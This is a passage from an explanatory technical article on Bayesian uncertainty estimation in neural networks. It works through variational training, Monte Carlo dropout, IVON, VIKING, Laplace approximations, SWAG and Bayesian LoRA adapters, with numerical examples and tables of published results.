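For a weight with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the penalty is ½ (0.25 + 0.01 − 1 + 4.605) = 1.93 nats. (A nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits.) Moving the mean away from zero contributes 0.125 nats, and the rest comes from the narrow width. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the penalty would be 0.44 nats. Reducing the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.1 is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the average log-likelihood of the whole training set by more than 1.49 nats. The total penalty for independent weights is the sum of their individual penalties.

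The best variance under this trade-off depends on the amount of data. Suppose that the log-likelihood of each of N training examples falls by ½(w − ŵ)² when the weight w differs from its best value ŵ. Giving the weight a variance of σ² then lowers the expected log-likelihood by ½Nσ², and the ELBO is highest at σ² = 1/(N + 1). The standard deviation is 0.1 with 99 examples and 0.01 with 9,999. In this simple case the result matches the exact posterior, and the width shrinks as the data accumulate, as epistemic uncertainty should.

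### Bayes by Backprop

Variational training of neural networks dates back to the early 1990s. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) made it practical with modern tools by introducing Bayes by Backprop. This method addresses a difficulty in differentiating the ELBO, which contains an average over random weights. A random draw has no derivative with respect to the mean and width of the distribution it came from.

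The solution is reparameterisation, which moves the randomness into a separate variable. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw noise ε from a standard normal distribution for every weight.
2. Form the weights as w = μ + σε, with σ = ln(1 + e^ρ) so that it stays positive.
3. Run the network with these weights and use backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, to find how the loss changes with each weight.
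4. Update μ and ρ by gradient descent.

Once ε is fixed, w is an ordinary function of μ and σ. A change in μ changes w by the same amount, and a change in σ changes w by ε times the change in σ. The data-fit gradient for μ is therefore the usual gradient for w, and the data-fit gradient for σ is that gradient multiplied by ε. The penalty term adds its own gradients.

For example, take μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1. A draw of ε = −1.2 gives w = 0.38, and a draw of ε = 1.2 gives w = 0.62. Suppose the loss has a gradient of 3 at the first value and 5 at the second. The gradients for σ are then −3.6 and 6, which average 1.2. Gradient descent therefore reduces σ, because the loss curves upwards and a wider spread of weights raises the average loss. In a flat region the gradients for σ would cancel, and only the prior would affect σ.

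The simplest scheme for training on small batches divides the penalty equally among them. Blundell and colleagues instead gave most of it to the first few batches in each pass through the data, so the prior dominated early in the pass and the data dominated later.

### What the first experiments found

The first test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. The comparison included dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to prevent overfitting. The table gives the share of test images each network misclassified.

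| Method | 400 units per layer | 1,200 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.83% | 1.88% |
| Dropout | 1.51% | 1.36% |
| Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | 1.82% | 2.04% |
| Bayes by Backprop, mixture prior | 1.36% | 1.32% |

With a plain Gaussian prior, the method was no better than ordinary training, and in the larger network it was worse. Good results required a prior that mixes a wide and a narrow Gaussian, both centred on zero. Even with this prior, the larger network misclassified only four fewer images in 10,000 than it did with dropout. Blundell and colleagues also tried learning the prior's settings from the data, but the results were worse. The prior has few parameters and adapts quickly, so it fitted the poor initial weights and then made it harder for training to move the weights away from those values.

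The learned widths were useful for shrinking the network. Removing the 75% of weights with the lowest ratio of |μ| to σ left the error at 1.24%, and removing 95% raised it only to 1.29%. The experiment didn't include removing weights by |μ| alone, so it is unclear how much the widths contributed.

Two other experiments tested the uncertainty more directly. In the first, on a noisy one-dimensional curve, the ranges predicted by Bayes by Backprop widened where there were no data, while an ordinary network's predicted variance shrank to zero there. In the second, a simulated game, an agent decided whether to eat mushrooms. Eating an edible mushroom earned 5 points, while eating a poisonous one lost 35 points half the time and earned 5 otherwise. At each step the agent drew two sets of weights, averaged the rewards they predicted and chose the action with the higher average, so uncertainty about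 the weights led it to try both options. It soon made almost no mistakes. An agent that always chose the action with the higher reward predicted by a single network ate nothing for about the first 1,000 steps.

### Noisy gradients and repeated predictions

Blundell and colleagues report that this method doubles the number of parameters and makes updates about twice as slow as dropout's. The larger problem is that the gradients are noisy. In the example above, the two gradients for σ were −3.6 and 6, though their average was only 1.2, and every weight adds randomness of this kind. Valdenegro-Toro reports that training takes several times as many passes through the data, and that on large models the loss can grow without limit.

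Part of the noise arises because all the examples in a batch share the same random deviations from the mean weights. A refinement called Flipout multiplies these deviations by random patterns of +1 and −1 that differ between examples. A Gaussian is symmetric about its mean, so flipping the signs doesn't change the distribution of any weight, but it makes the gradients from different examples less alike, so more of the noise cancels. Flipout makes training steadier, although Valdenegro-Toro warns that large networks can still fail.

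Prediction is also slower, because each sampled network in the average needs its own run. Putting distributions on only some layers can save time. Gillis and Trappenberg describe an extreme version, the variational Bayesian last layer, in which only the output weights are uncertain. The output is then a weighted sum of fixed features, so the predictive variance has an exact formula and one run is enough, but the method ignores uncertainty about the features.

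### Dropout as a variational method

Many networks already contain a source of randomness called dropout. Each unit stays on with probability p and otherwise outputs zero, with a new random choice for each training example. Dropout is normally turned off when the network makes predictions. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on and treating the variation between runs as uncertainty, a method called Monte Carlo dropout.

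Their justification is that dropout training already maximises an ELBO, at least approximately. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero. Gal and Ghahramani therefore describe these weights with a mixture of two Gaussians:

q(w) = p · N(m, σ²) + (1 − p) · N(0, σ²)

Here m is the list of learned weights. Because σ is very small, the weights lie very close to m with probability p and very close to zero otherwise. A single random dropout pattern per example gives an estimate of the data-fit term. The distance from the prior reduces approximately to a penalty on the squared weights, which many networks already use. The ordinary dropout loss is therefore a variational objective for a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that places a distribution directly on functions.

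A prediction takes T runs with different units switched off. Their average is the predicted mean, and the predictive variance is the variance of the runs plus a constant noise variance 1/τ, with

τ = p l² / (2Nλ)

In this formula, N is the number of training examples, λ is the strength of the weight penalty and l is a length scale from the prior. Suppose p = 0.8, l = 1, N = 1,000 and λ = 0.0001. Then τ = 4 and the noise variance is 0.25. If five runs give 9.6, 10.4, 10.1, 9.7 and 10.2, their mean is 10 and their variance is 0.092. The total variance is then 0.342, so the standard deviation is 0.58. This noise variance is the same for every input, but the network can also be built to output a variance.

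Gal and Ghahramani illustrated Monte Carlo dropout with about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. Far beyond the training period, an ordinary dropout network predicted an implausible value with no indication that it was unreliable. Monte Carlo dropout predicted an equally wrong value, but with a wide uncertainty range. The width of the range also depended on the network's activation function (the fixed curve each unit applies). For a network with a different activation function, they drew the range at eight standard deviations instead of two to make it easier to see.

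Monte Carlo dropout is appealing in practice because it adds no parameters, works on networks that already use dropout, and allows its runs to be done in parallel. In 2026, Gillis and Trappenberg still classed it as a widely used baseline.

### Does dropout's spread reflect the data?

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that the method is mostly not Bayesian. They point out that the user picks the keep probability p by hand, for example to maximise accuracy. With p = 1 there is no uncertainty, and with p = 0 every weight is zero.

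Suppose a weight has a learned value of 2 and dropout keeps it with probability p = 0.8. It is 2 in 80% of runs and 0 in the rest, so its mean is 1.6 and its standard deviation is 0.8, whether it was learned from 100 examples or a million. A Gaussian trained variationally would be 100 times narrower with a million examples than with 100. Redundancy does reduce dropout's spread. If 100 units do the same job, each with a weight of 0.02, their combined output still has a mean of 1.6, but its standard deviation is 0.08. Training can encourage this redundancy, because the loss penalises dropout patterns that give poor predictions, so the spread may shrink indirectly.

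Valdenegro-Toro compared several methods on training sets of different sizes. On a noisy sine curve, Monte Carlo dropout's uncertainty looked about the same at every size, while Flipout's fell clearly as examples were added. Dropout's uncertainty did fall on a classification task with two interlocking half-moons, but nothing in the method ensures that it will fall with more data.

Le Folgoc and colleagues object mainly that dropout changes the Bayesian model and that the positions of its alternative networks are an artefact of its design. They fitted a model with ten weights, for which the exact posterior is a single Gaussian. Dropout allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of this model, each with a different subset of the weights set to zero. None of these versions was the true model, so the true model had zero probability. Replacing each version's exact weights with a very narrow Gaussian would make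 the probability density at the true model tiny instead of zero. It would not fix the more serious problem, which is that the versions differ in which weights are missing, and this has no connection with the weight values that the data leave uncertain.

The two papers are mathematically compatible. Gal and Ghahramani show that dropout is variational inference for a particular model, and Le Folgoc and colleagues reply that this is not the model the user set out to fit. They read dropout as adding a prior belief that many weights are zero, then sampling the on-off choices from that prior without updating them.

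Defenders of the method usually reply that the dropout rate doesn't have to stay fixed. A user can choose it by negative log-likelihood on held-out data instead of accuracy, and Gillis and Trappenberg point to several methods that learn it during training. This corrects the overall scale of the uncertainty, but the rate also controls how strongly dropout regularises the network, so the value that gives the best uncertainty may not give the best predictions. A single tuned rate also can't correct a spread that is too wide for some inputs and too narrow for others.

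### IVON: scaling up the factorised Gaussian

For years after 2015, variational training could not match ordinary training on large networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues matched it in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks* (2024), using an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton).

Most large networks train with Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjust the step size for each weight using a running average of its squared gradients. IVON instead keeps a running estimate h of the curvature of the loss for each weight. It uses h to set the step size and also the width of the Gaussian:

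σ = 1 / √(λ(h + δ))

Here λ is normally the number of training examples and δ represents the prior. The one-weight example follows the same rule, with h = 1 and λδ = 1. Weights for which the loss is sharply curved get narrow Gaussians, and no separate gradient descent on σ is necessary.

To estimate the curvature, IVON draws weights w from the current Gaussian, calculates the gradient g and multiplies it by (w − μ)/σ². For the two draws in the Bayes by Backprop example, this gives −36 and 60. Over many draws the average is the true curvature, about 8.3 if the loss is an exact parabola. Because single estimates are so noisy, IVON averages over roughly the last 100,000 updates in a typical setting, and a correction term keeps h positive when single estimates are negative. An earlier method needed the squared gradient of every example separately and took 0.68 hours to train a small image classifier,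 compared with 0.38 hours for both IVON and AdamW.

Shen and colleagues trained language models with the GPT-2 architecture on 49.2 billion tokens (word fragments) and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the actual text. The largest model, with 773 million parameters, reached a perplexity of 12.6 with IVON and 13.0 with AdamW, a difference of about 3% in probability per token on a geometric average. IVON lowered the smaller models' perplexity by 0.2 and 0.4. These gains are modest, and the comparison may slightly favour IVON because its settings were tuned on a smaller model, while AdamW's came from earlier work.

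The results for uncertainty are stronger. The next table compares small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes. Calibration error is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy.

| Method | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.86% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.09% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
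| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.85% | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| IVON | 92.71% | 0.219 | 0.008 |

Bayes by Backprop was no better than ordinary training here, which supports its poor reputation. Monte Carlo dropout was less accurate than IVON but as well calibrated, despite the theoretical objections to it.

Most of the improvement in calibration comes from averaging over sampled networks, not from the training itself. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, ordinary gradient descent reached 76.6% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.038. IVON's mean weights alone gave 77.3% and 0.035, and averaging 64 sampled networks gave 77.5% and 0.022. On the smaller TinyImageNet, the mean weights had a calibration error of 0.150, slightly worse than the 0.138 from ordinary training, while the average of 64 networks had 0.019. Running only the mean weights saves time but loses most of the improvement in calibration.

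IVON needed noticeably more time and memory than Adam to train the language models, although Shen and colleagues describe the resources the two methods need as nearly identical. Training time rose from 15.0 to 18.5 hours (23%) for the model with 125 million parameters, and from 37.5 to 44.7 hours (19%) for the one with 355 million. Memory use rose by 6% and 17%, respectively. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra sampling and unoptimised code may be responsible.

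IVON is also very sensitive to the starting value of h. On CIFAR-10, a value of 0.5 gave 92.7% accuracy, 0.01 gave 86.7% and 0.001 gave 9.9%, which is no better than guessing. A smaller h means a wider Gaussian. With 50,000 training images, and ignoring the prior, a value of 0.001 gives every weight a standard deviation of about 0.14, compared with 0.006 for a value of 0.5, so the noise probably overwhelms the signal from the start. IVON also works poorly with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales the values inside a network during training.

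Another setting, λ, can be changed from its strict Bayesian value. Making it larger than the number of examples gives the data more weight and narrows every Gaussian. Shen and colleagues do this when adapting language models to very small datasets. Odgers and colleagues note that many variational methods for deep networks reweight the objective in a similar way without a theoretical reason. The width of the Gaussians is then partly a tuning choice, as it is with dropout.

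Researchers still use IVON. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) applies it to in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. But IVON has not become a standard method in the field. The timeline of methods in Gillis and Trappenberg's 2026 survey includes no whole-network variational method newer than Monte Carlo dropout.

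### VIKING: dropping the independence assumption

IVON still treats every weight as independent, which suits neural networks badly. *VIKING* (Fadel, Roy et al., 2025) illustrates this with a tiny network that multiplies its input by w₂, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies by w₁. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ leaves the output unchanged, so the data can determine the product of the weights but not the weights themselves. A factorised Gaussian can't vary the two weights together in this way. If it is wide in both weights, most draws change the product and fit the data badly, while a Gaussian narrow in both leaves out many networks that fit equally well.

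Adding correlations to the Gaussian does not always improve the approximation. In Le Folgoc and colleagues' ten-weight example, the divergence between the exact posterior and the approximation was 3.19 for the factorised Gaussian, 1.70 with one correlated direction, 4.25 with four and 0.84 with ten. A richer family always contains a better approximation, but noisy training may not find it.

VIKING keeps the number of settings very small. It divides all possible changes to the weights into two groups, according to whether they affect the loss on the training examples. Changes that leave it the same, at least for small steps, form the kernel, and those at right angles to the kernel form the image. Each group has one standard deviation, σ_ker or σ_im, for the entire network. To draw a set of weights, VIKING takes random noise ε, splits it into its two parts and computes

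w = μ + σ_ker ε_ker + σ_im ε_im

The linear model y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows the effect. If x₁ = x₂ in every training example, raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount changes none of the training predictions, so this direction is in the kernel. With σ_ker = 1 and σ_im = 0.1, the variance of the prediction is 0.02 at the familiar input (1, 1) and 2 at the unfamiliar input (1, −1). Independent Gaussians of equal width over the two weights would give the same variance at both inputs.

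The split is hard to compute. For a network with 21.7 million parameters, a matrix describing the kernel would have about 470 trillion entries. Fadel and colleagues avoid storing it by solving a system of equations with repeated gradient calculations, one batch at a time. Because the kernel changes whenever the mean weights change, they reuse part of the previous noise at each update and mix in fresh noise. Without the fresh noise, the network fitted the training data fastest but did worse on new data.

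Their results against IVON, and against the same network without any uncertainty, were:

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | IVON accuracy | VIKING accuracy | Ordinary log-loss | IVON log-loss | VIKING log-loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.6% | 98.9% | 99.1% | 0.070 | 0.043 | 0.055 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 94.7% | 94.3% | 96.0% | 0.201 | 0.302 | 0.177 |
| CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 83.5% | 87.7% | 0.536 | 0.817 | 0.407 |
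| Imagenette | 85.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 0.481 | 0.656 | 0.403 |

VIKING was the most accurate of the three on all four datasets and had the best log-loss (negative log-likelihood) on all but MNIST. However, IVON's 83.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far below the 92.7% that Shen and colleagues reported with a network of similar size. The ordinary network was also about eight to ten percentage points less accurate than theirs, so the training set-up must have differed, and IVON may not have performed as well as it can.

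The calibration errors in the same experiments are harder to use. Fadel and colleagues report an error of 0.247 for the ordinary network on MNIST, which had an average confidence of 99.6% and an accuracy of 98.6%. With those figures, the calibration error as usually defined could not exceed 0.018, so they probably calculated it differently.

Researchers also disagree about what IVON learns. Fadel and colleagues found that its widths on CIFAR-10 were nearly the same for every weight, which suggests a poor approximation to the posterior. On a sine curve with ten data points, they saw little useful variation between networks sampled from IVON, while those sampled from VIKING varied more near the edge of the data and beyond. But Shen and colleagues used IVON's widths and only the training data to estimate how the loss on unseen ImageNet photographs would change. Their estimate followed the true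 loss closely, while a similar estimate from AdamW's squared gradients did not. The widths may therefore contain useful information for some networks but little for others.

A version of VIKING that needs less compute trains the network as usual and then adjusts only the two standard deviations. This worked well in a small test on pictures of clothing, although learning the mean weights at the same time worked better. Starting from a partly trained network also saved time, but starting from a fully trained one could leave the optimisation stuck. Fadel and colleagues suspect that the loss rises too steeply around a fully trained solution for random draws to be useful.

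VIKING's extra computation comes mainly from repeated gradient calculations. Ordinary training needs one backward pass through the network per update, while VIKING needs one for each step of its equation solver, for every sampled set of weights. Fadel and colleagues consider this manageable with one sample and a few steps. However, their largest network has 21.7 million parameters, and the largest language model that Shen and colleagues trained with IVON has about 36 times as many.

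## How is a Gaussian over the weights fitted to a network that is already trained?

The Laplace approximation can be applied to a network that is already trained, whereas Bayes by Backprop and IVON change how the network trains. It leaves the trained weights unchanged and calculates how far each could move before the fit to the data became noticeably worse. Weights that could move a long way get wide Gaussians. The idea dates from the 18th century, and MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992.

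### Curvature gives the width

Let L(w) be minus the logarithm of the likelihood times the prior:

L(w) = −ln p(D | w) − ln p(w)

By Bayes' rule, the posterior over the weights w is proportional to exp(−L(w)). For a network trained with a penalty on squared weights, L is the usual loss, summed (not averaged) over the training examples, plus the penalty, which corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. Training therefore already searches for the peak of the posterior, w*.

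Close to w*, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

L(w) ≈ L(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

The matrix H, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives of L, which measure its curvature. The expansion of L around w* has no first-order term because the slope is zero at a minimum. Substituting the expansion into exp(−L) gives a Gaussian with mean w* and covariance Σ = H⁻¹.

Suppose a network has one weight, with a trained value of 0.7, and the curvature of L at that value is 400. The fitted Gaussian has a variance of 1/400 = 0.0025, so its standard deviation is 0.05. Moving the weight from 0.7 to 0.75 raises L by ½ × 400 × 0.0025 = 0.5, which lowers the posterior density to 61% of its peak. With a curvature of 4, the standard deviation would be 0.5.

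A prior with variance γ² adds 1/γ² to the curvature of every weight. If γ² = 1, the prior contributes 1 of the 400 and the data contribute 399. In directions where the data contribute nothing, the standard deviation is simply γ, so the user has assumed the uncertainty there. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, note that it usually helps to tune γ after training. One way is to choose the value with the best likelihood on held-out data. Another is to maximise the evidence, which the Laplace approximation estimates for a network with k weights as

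p(D) ≈ exp(−L(w*)) (2π)^(k/2) (det Σ)^(1/2)

Fitting the Gaussian this way needs no held-out data, but it assumes that the posterior is close to Gaussian. The posterior may instead have several separate peaks or be skewed. Training also often stops before the gradient reaches zero, so w* may not be exactly at a peak.

### Shrinking the covariance matrix

For a network with a million weights, the Gaussian's covariance matrix has a trillion entries. Storing them at four bytes each takes 4 terabytes, and inverting H takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. Practical versions of the method therefore simplify the matrix, usually in more than one way.

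The Gauss–Newton approximation simplifies the second derivatives. Take squared error with a noise variance of 1. If one example has an error of r = y − f, its contribution to the curvature for a single weight is

(f′)² − r f″

where f′ and f″ are the first and second derivatives of the network's output with respect to that weight. Gauss–Newton keeps only (f′)², so it needs no second derivatives of the network. With f′ = 2, f″ = 2 and r = 0.2, the exact value is 3.6 and the approximation gives 4. With r = 3, the exact value is −2 and the approximation still gives 4. A negative total curvature would have no corresponding standard deviation, and the Gauss–Newton version can never be negative.

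Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, point out that dropping the second term is exact in two cases. Either the network fits every example perfectly, which would be a sign of overfitting, or its output is a linear function of its weights. They conclude that using Gauss–Newton in effect replaces the network with a linear one.

The Gauss–Newton matrix is still as large as H. Kronecker factoring reduces its size by treating each layer separately. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and the method approximates its trillion-entry block with two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other how sensitive the loss is to the layer's outputs. They contain 2 million numbers in total, and a computer can invert them separately. The approximation discards all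 correlations between layers, along with any pattern inside a layer that doesn't split into an input part and an output part.

A diagonal approximation simplifies further by keeping only one number per weight, which discards all correlations between weights. In the comparison by Daxberger and colleagues, diagonal versions performed significantly worse than Kronecker-factored ones.

The last-layer version instead treats only the output layer's weights as uncertain and fixes the rest. If that layer combines 512 features into ten class scores, it has 5,120 weights (ignoring constants), and the full covariance matrix has 26 million entries, which fits easily in memory. Like the variational Bayesian last layer, this version ignores uncertainty about the features. Even so, Daxberger and colleagues found that for networks already trained, it usually beat the version covering all the weights.

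### Predicting with a linearised network

The simplest way to make a prediction is to replace the network with its straight-line approximation around the trained weights:

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w*) + g(x)ᵀ (w − w*)

The gradient g(x) gives the rate at which the output for input x changes with each weight. Because this is linear in w, a Gaussian over the weights becomes a Gaussian over the output, with mean f(x, w*) and variance g(x)ᵀ Σ g(x). Adding the noise gives

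predictive variance = g(x)ᵀ Σ g(x) + σ²

For the single weight with a variance of 0.0025, the output at an input with a gradient of 3 has a variance of 9 × 0.0025 = 0.0225. Adding a noise variance of 0.04 gives a total of 0.0625, so the standard deviation is 0.25. At an input with a gradient of 10, the standard deviation is 0.54. The prediction is the same as the original network's. In classification, the Gaussian describes the class scores, which are turned into probabilities by a further approximation or by sampling that takes little compute.

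It would seem more faithful to draw weights from the Gaussian and run the real network with them, as variational methods do. Immer and colleagues compared the two approaches on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using the same Kronecker-factored Gaussian for both:

| Prediction method | Accuracy, clothing | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Log-loss, CIFAR-10 | Calibration error, CIFAR-10 |
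|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weights only | 91.39% | 80.92% | 0.605 | 0.066 |
| Sampled weights | 84.42% | 21.74% | 2.114 | 0.095 |
| Sampled weights, narrowed Gaussian | 91.20% | 80.78% | 0.588 | 0.052 |
| Linearised network | 92.25% | 81.37% | 0.601 | 0.084 |

With sampling, the network lost most of its accuracy on CIFAR-10. The third row uses dampening, which earlier work had applied to the Kronecker factors. Immer and colleagues argue that dampening avoided the problem only because it can shrink the covariance.

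A classifier with two weights, a slope and a shift, illustrates the cause. The data change from one class to the other as x increases, so only positive slopes are plausible. The exact posterior over the slope is skewed and stays above zero, but the Laplace Gaussian is symmetric and extends to negative slopes. A network sampled with a negative slope predicts the classes in reverse. The linearised network extrapolates from its behaviour at the trained weights, so the same sample harms its predictions much less.

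Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, focus on a different weakness, which arises because different weights can describe the same function. VIKING also addresses this redundancy. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, both equal to 1 after training. Raising one weight by t and lowering the other by t leaves their product unchanged to first order, so the Gauss–Newton curvature in this direction is zero and only the prior limits the Gaussian's width. But the actual product is (1 + t)(1 − t) = 1 − t², so at t = 1 the real network outputs zero for every input, while the linearised network's output is unchanged. The equivalent weights lie along a curve, but the Gaussian extends along a straight line that touches the curve only at the trained weights.

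Miani's thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) attributes the poor fit of sampled Laplace networks to this misalignment. To correct this, Roy and colleagues draw weights with a random walk that follows the curved geometry. The thesis also develops a simpler Gaussian with variance one in directions that leave the training predictions unchanged and zero in all others. This Gaussian is close to VIKING with its second width set to zero, but it needs no variational training.

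Linearisation does not guarantee better uncertainty estimates than the plain network. On CIFAR-10, its calibration error was 0.084, against 0.066 for the plain network. On eight small classification datasets from the UCI repository, Immer and colleagues found that its log-loss was worse than the plain network's on five. The difference was tiny on four of those five, but on a set of handwritten digits the log-loss rose from 0.094 to 0.250.

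### *Laplace Redux*

By 2021 the components of a practical Laplace approximation existed, but researchers were still writing their own code for them, often hundreds of lines. Daxberger and colleagues released a library that applies the method to a trained PyTorch network with a few lines of code. By default it uses a Kronecker-factored Gauss–Newton matrix on the last layer and sets the prior by maximising the evidence. *laplax* (2025) provides similar tools for the JAX framework.

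The main advantage of the Laplace approximation is speed. Daxberger and colleagues found that it added negligible training and prediction time to an ordinary network, while deep ensembles and variational training took two to five times as long. On their image benchmarks, it kept the original accuracy and had the lowest calibration error of the methods they compared. They also tested it on five realistic changes of data, such as tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from new regions. In those tests it was much better calibrated than the plain network and about as well calibrated as temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's scores by one number chosen on held-out data.

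A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 76.1% on unfamiliar images, taken from other datasets. The default Laplace version lowered this to 69.0%, and a variant with a different estimate of the curvature lowered it to 55.7%. But the probability that an unfamiliar image got a lower confidence than a familiar one barely changed, rising from 92.1% to 92.2% with the default version and 92.4% with the variant. The method mostly lowered confidence in general, which makes individual probabilities less overconfident but does little to help a user pick out the unfamiliar images.

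### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative values with zero. Such a network divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each one. If you multiply an input by an ever larger number δ, it eventually stays within one region, where the class score grows linearly with δ. The classifier then becomes almost 100% confident about an input that resembles nothing in its training data.

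Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that a Gaussian over the weights prevents this in classifiers with two classes. If the linearised network has a score f with variance v, the probability of the first class is approximately

1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), with z = f / √(1 + πv/8)

Far from the data, the variance grows with δ² and its square root with δ. The numerator and denominator therefore grow at the same rate, and z approaches a constant. If only the last layer has a Gaussian, with mean μ, the limit of |z| is at most

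‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)

where λ is the smallest variance of the Gaussian in any direction. A narrow Gaussian therefore gives a weak guarantee. The result requires only a Gaussian, not one that approximates the posterior well. The predicted class never changes either, because z has the same sign as f.

For example, suppose f = 2δ and v = δ². At δ = 1, the plain network is 88% confident and the Gaussian version is 84% confident. At δ = 10, the plain network is more than 99.9999% confident and the Gaussian version is 96% confident, which is its limit as δ grows. The theorem guarantees a limit below 100%, but the ideal confidence for a meaningless input is 50%.

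Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) address this gap themselves in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*. They add a random function, equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU units, whose variance is negligible near the data and grows as δ³ further away. The score grows as δ but its standard deviation grows as δ^1.5, so z falls towards zero and the classes approach equal probability.

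Experimental results matched the theorem. Kristiadi and colleagues trained a network to separate two CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on noise images scaled up by a factor of 100. The plain network was 98.9% confident and the last-layer Laplace version 50.6%. However, they had chosen the prior variance partly to give low confidence on unscaled noise images. A wider prior lowers confidence on all inputs, including those the network classifies correctly, and confidence on ordinary test photographs also fell, from 96.3% to 76.4%.

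The proof covers only two-class problems, and experiments with more classes gave less consistent results. With all ten MNIST digits and noise scaled by 2,000, the last-layer version was still 99.9% confident, compared with 55.6% for a Kronecker-factored Gaussian over all layers. On CIFAR-10 the last-layer version did better, with 17.4% confidence against 61.8%. It also processed the CIFAR-10 test images in 1.7 seconds, while the Kronecker-factored version took 151.

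### SWAG: a Gaussian from the path of the weights

SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian), introduced in 2019, does not use second derivatives. Gradient descent on small batches never settles completely, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Late in training, SWAG uses a step size large enough to keep the weights moving, saves them at intervals and fits a Gaussian to the saved values.

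Suppose five saved values of one weight are 0.48, 0.55, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.54. Their mean is 0.50 and their variance is 0.0019, so the Gaussian has a standard deviation of 0.043. SWAG fits a Gaussian to every weight this way and adds a term for correlations between weights, estimated from the last few saved networks. With 20 saved networks, this term can describe only about 20 directions, but SWAG needs to store only 20 copies of the weights for it instead of a full covariance matrix.

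The weights tend to move further in flat directions than in steep ones, so their path contains some of the same information as the curvature. But the path's spread also depends on the step size and the batch size, which don't appear in Bayes' rule. Doubling the step size widens the Gaussian even if the data and the prior stay the same.

SWAG is also less convenient than the Laplace approximation because it needs extra training, and networks with batch normalisation have to recompute their internal averages for every sampled set of weights. In the tests by Daxberger and colleagues, SWAG almost doubled the training time, and with the recommended 30 samples it made prediction more than ten times slower. With SWAG, average confidence on unfamiliar images was 68.1% for the CIFAR-10 network, close to the default Laplace result, and 75.8% for the MNIST network, no better than the plain network's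 75.0%.

### Gaussians on language-model adapters

Large language models have billions of weights, so even Kronecker factors over the whole network are expensive. Most current methods put the Gaussian on a small set of weights added during fine-tuning, when a trained model learns a new task. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

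W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is 4,096 × 4,096, it has 16.8 million entries. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 × 8 and A is 8 × 4,096, so the adapter has 65,536 entries, or 0.4% as many as W₀.

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA, which trains the adapter as usual and then fits a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation to it. The paper argues for focusing on fine-tuning because pre-training uses so much data that Bayesian methods have no clear advantage there. Pre-trained models are also already reasonably well calibrated, while fine-tuning tends to make calibration worse.

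*BLoB* (2024) instead applies Bayes by Backprop to the adapter. Every entry of A gets a mean and a standard deviation, while B stays an ordinary matrix:

W = W₀ + B(A_μ + A_σ · ε)

Here ε is fresh random noise for each entry. BLoB also uses Flipout, so that training converges faster.

Two later methods need far fewer standard deviations. ScalaBL (2025) places a Gaussian only on a short list of numbers between B and A. At rank 8, it needs eight standard deviations per weight matrix, compared with 32,768 for BLoB on the 4,096-wide matrix. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) presents TFB, which starts from a finished adapter and uses one noise level for the entire model. It searches for the largest noise level that leaves the loss on a reference dataset almost unchanged, which is a looser criterion than fitting a posterior.

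In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) reran all four on the Qwen3 family of open-weight language models. The table below covers the 8-billion-parameter model on two multiple-choice tests. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions. In Winogrande, the model chooses which of two names or nouns fits a blank in a sentence, and for this test it was trained on 640 examples.

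| Method | Accuracy, ARC | Calibration error, ARC | Log-loss, ARC | Accuracy, Winogrande | Calibration error, Winogrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 91.2% | 0.079 | 0.833 | 76.0% | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.2% | 0.028 | 0.277 | 76.0% | 0.126 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 87.9% | 0.429 | 0.853 | 76.0% | 0.189 |
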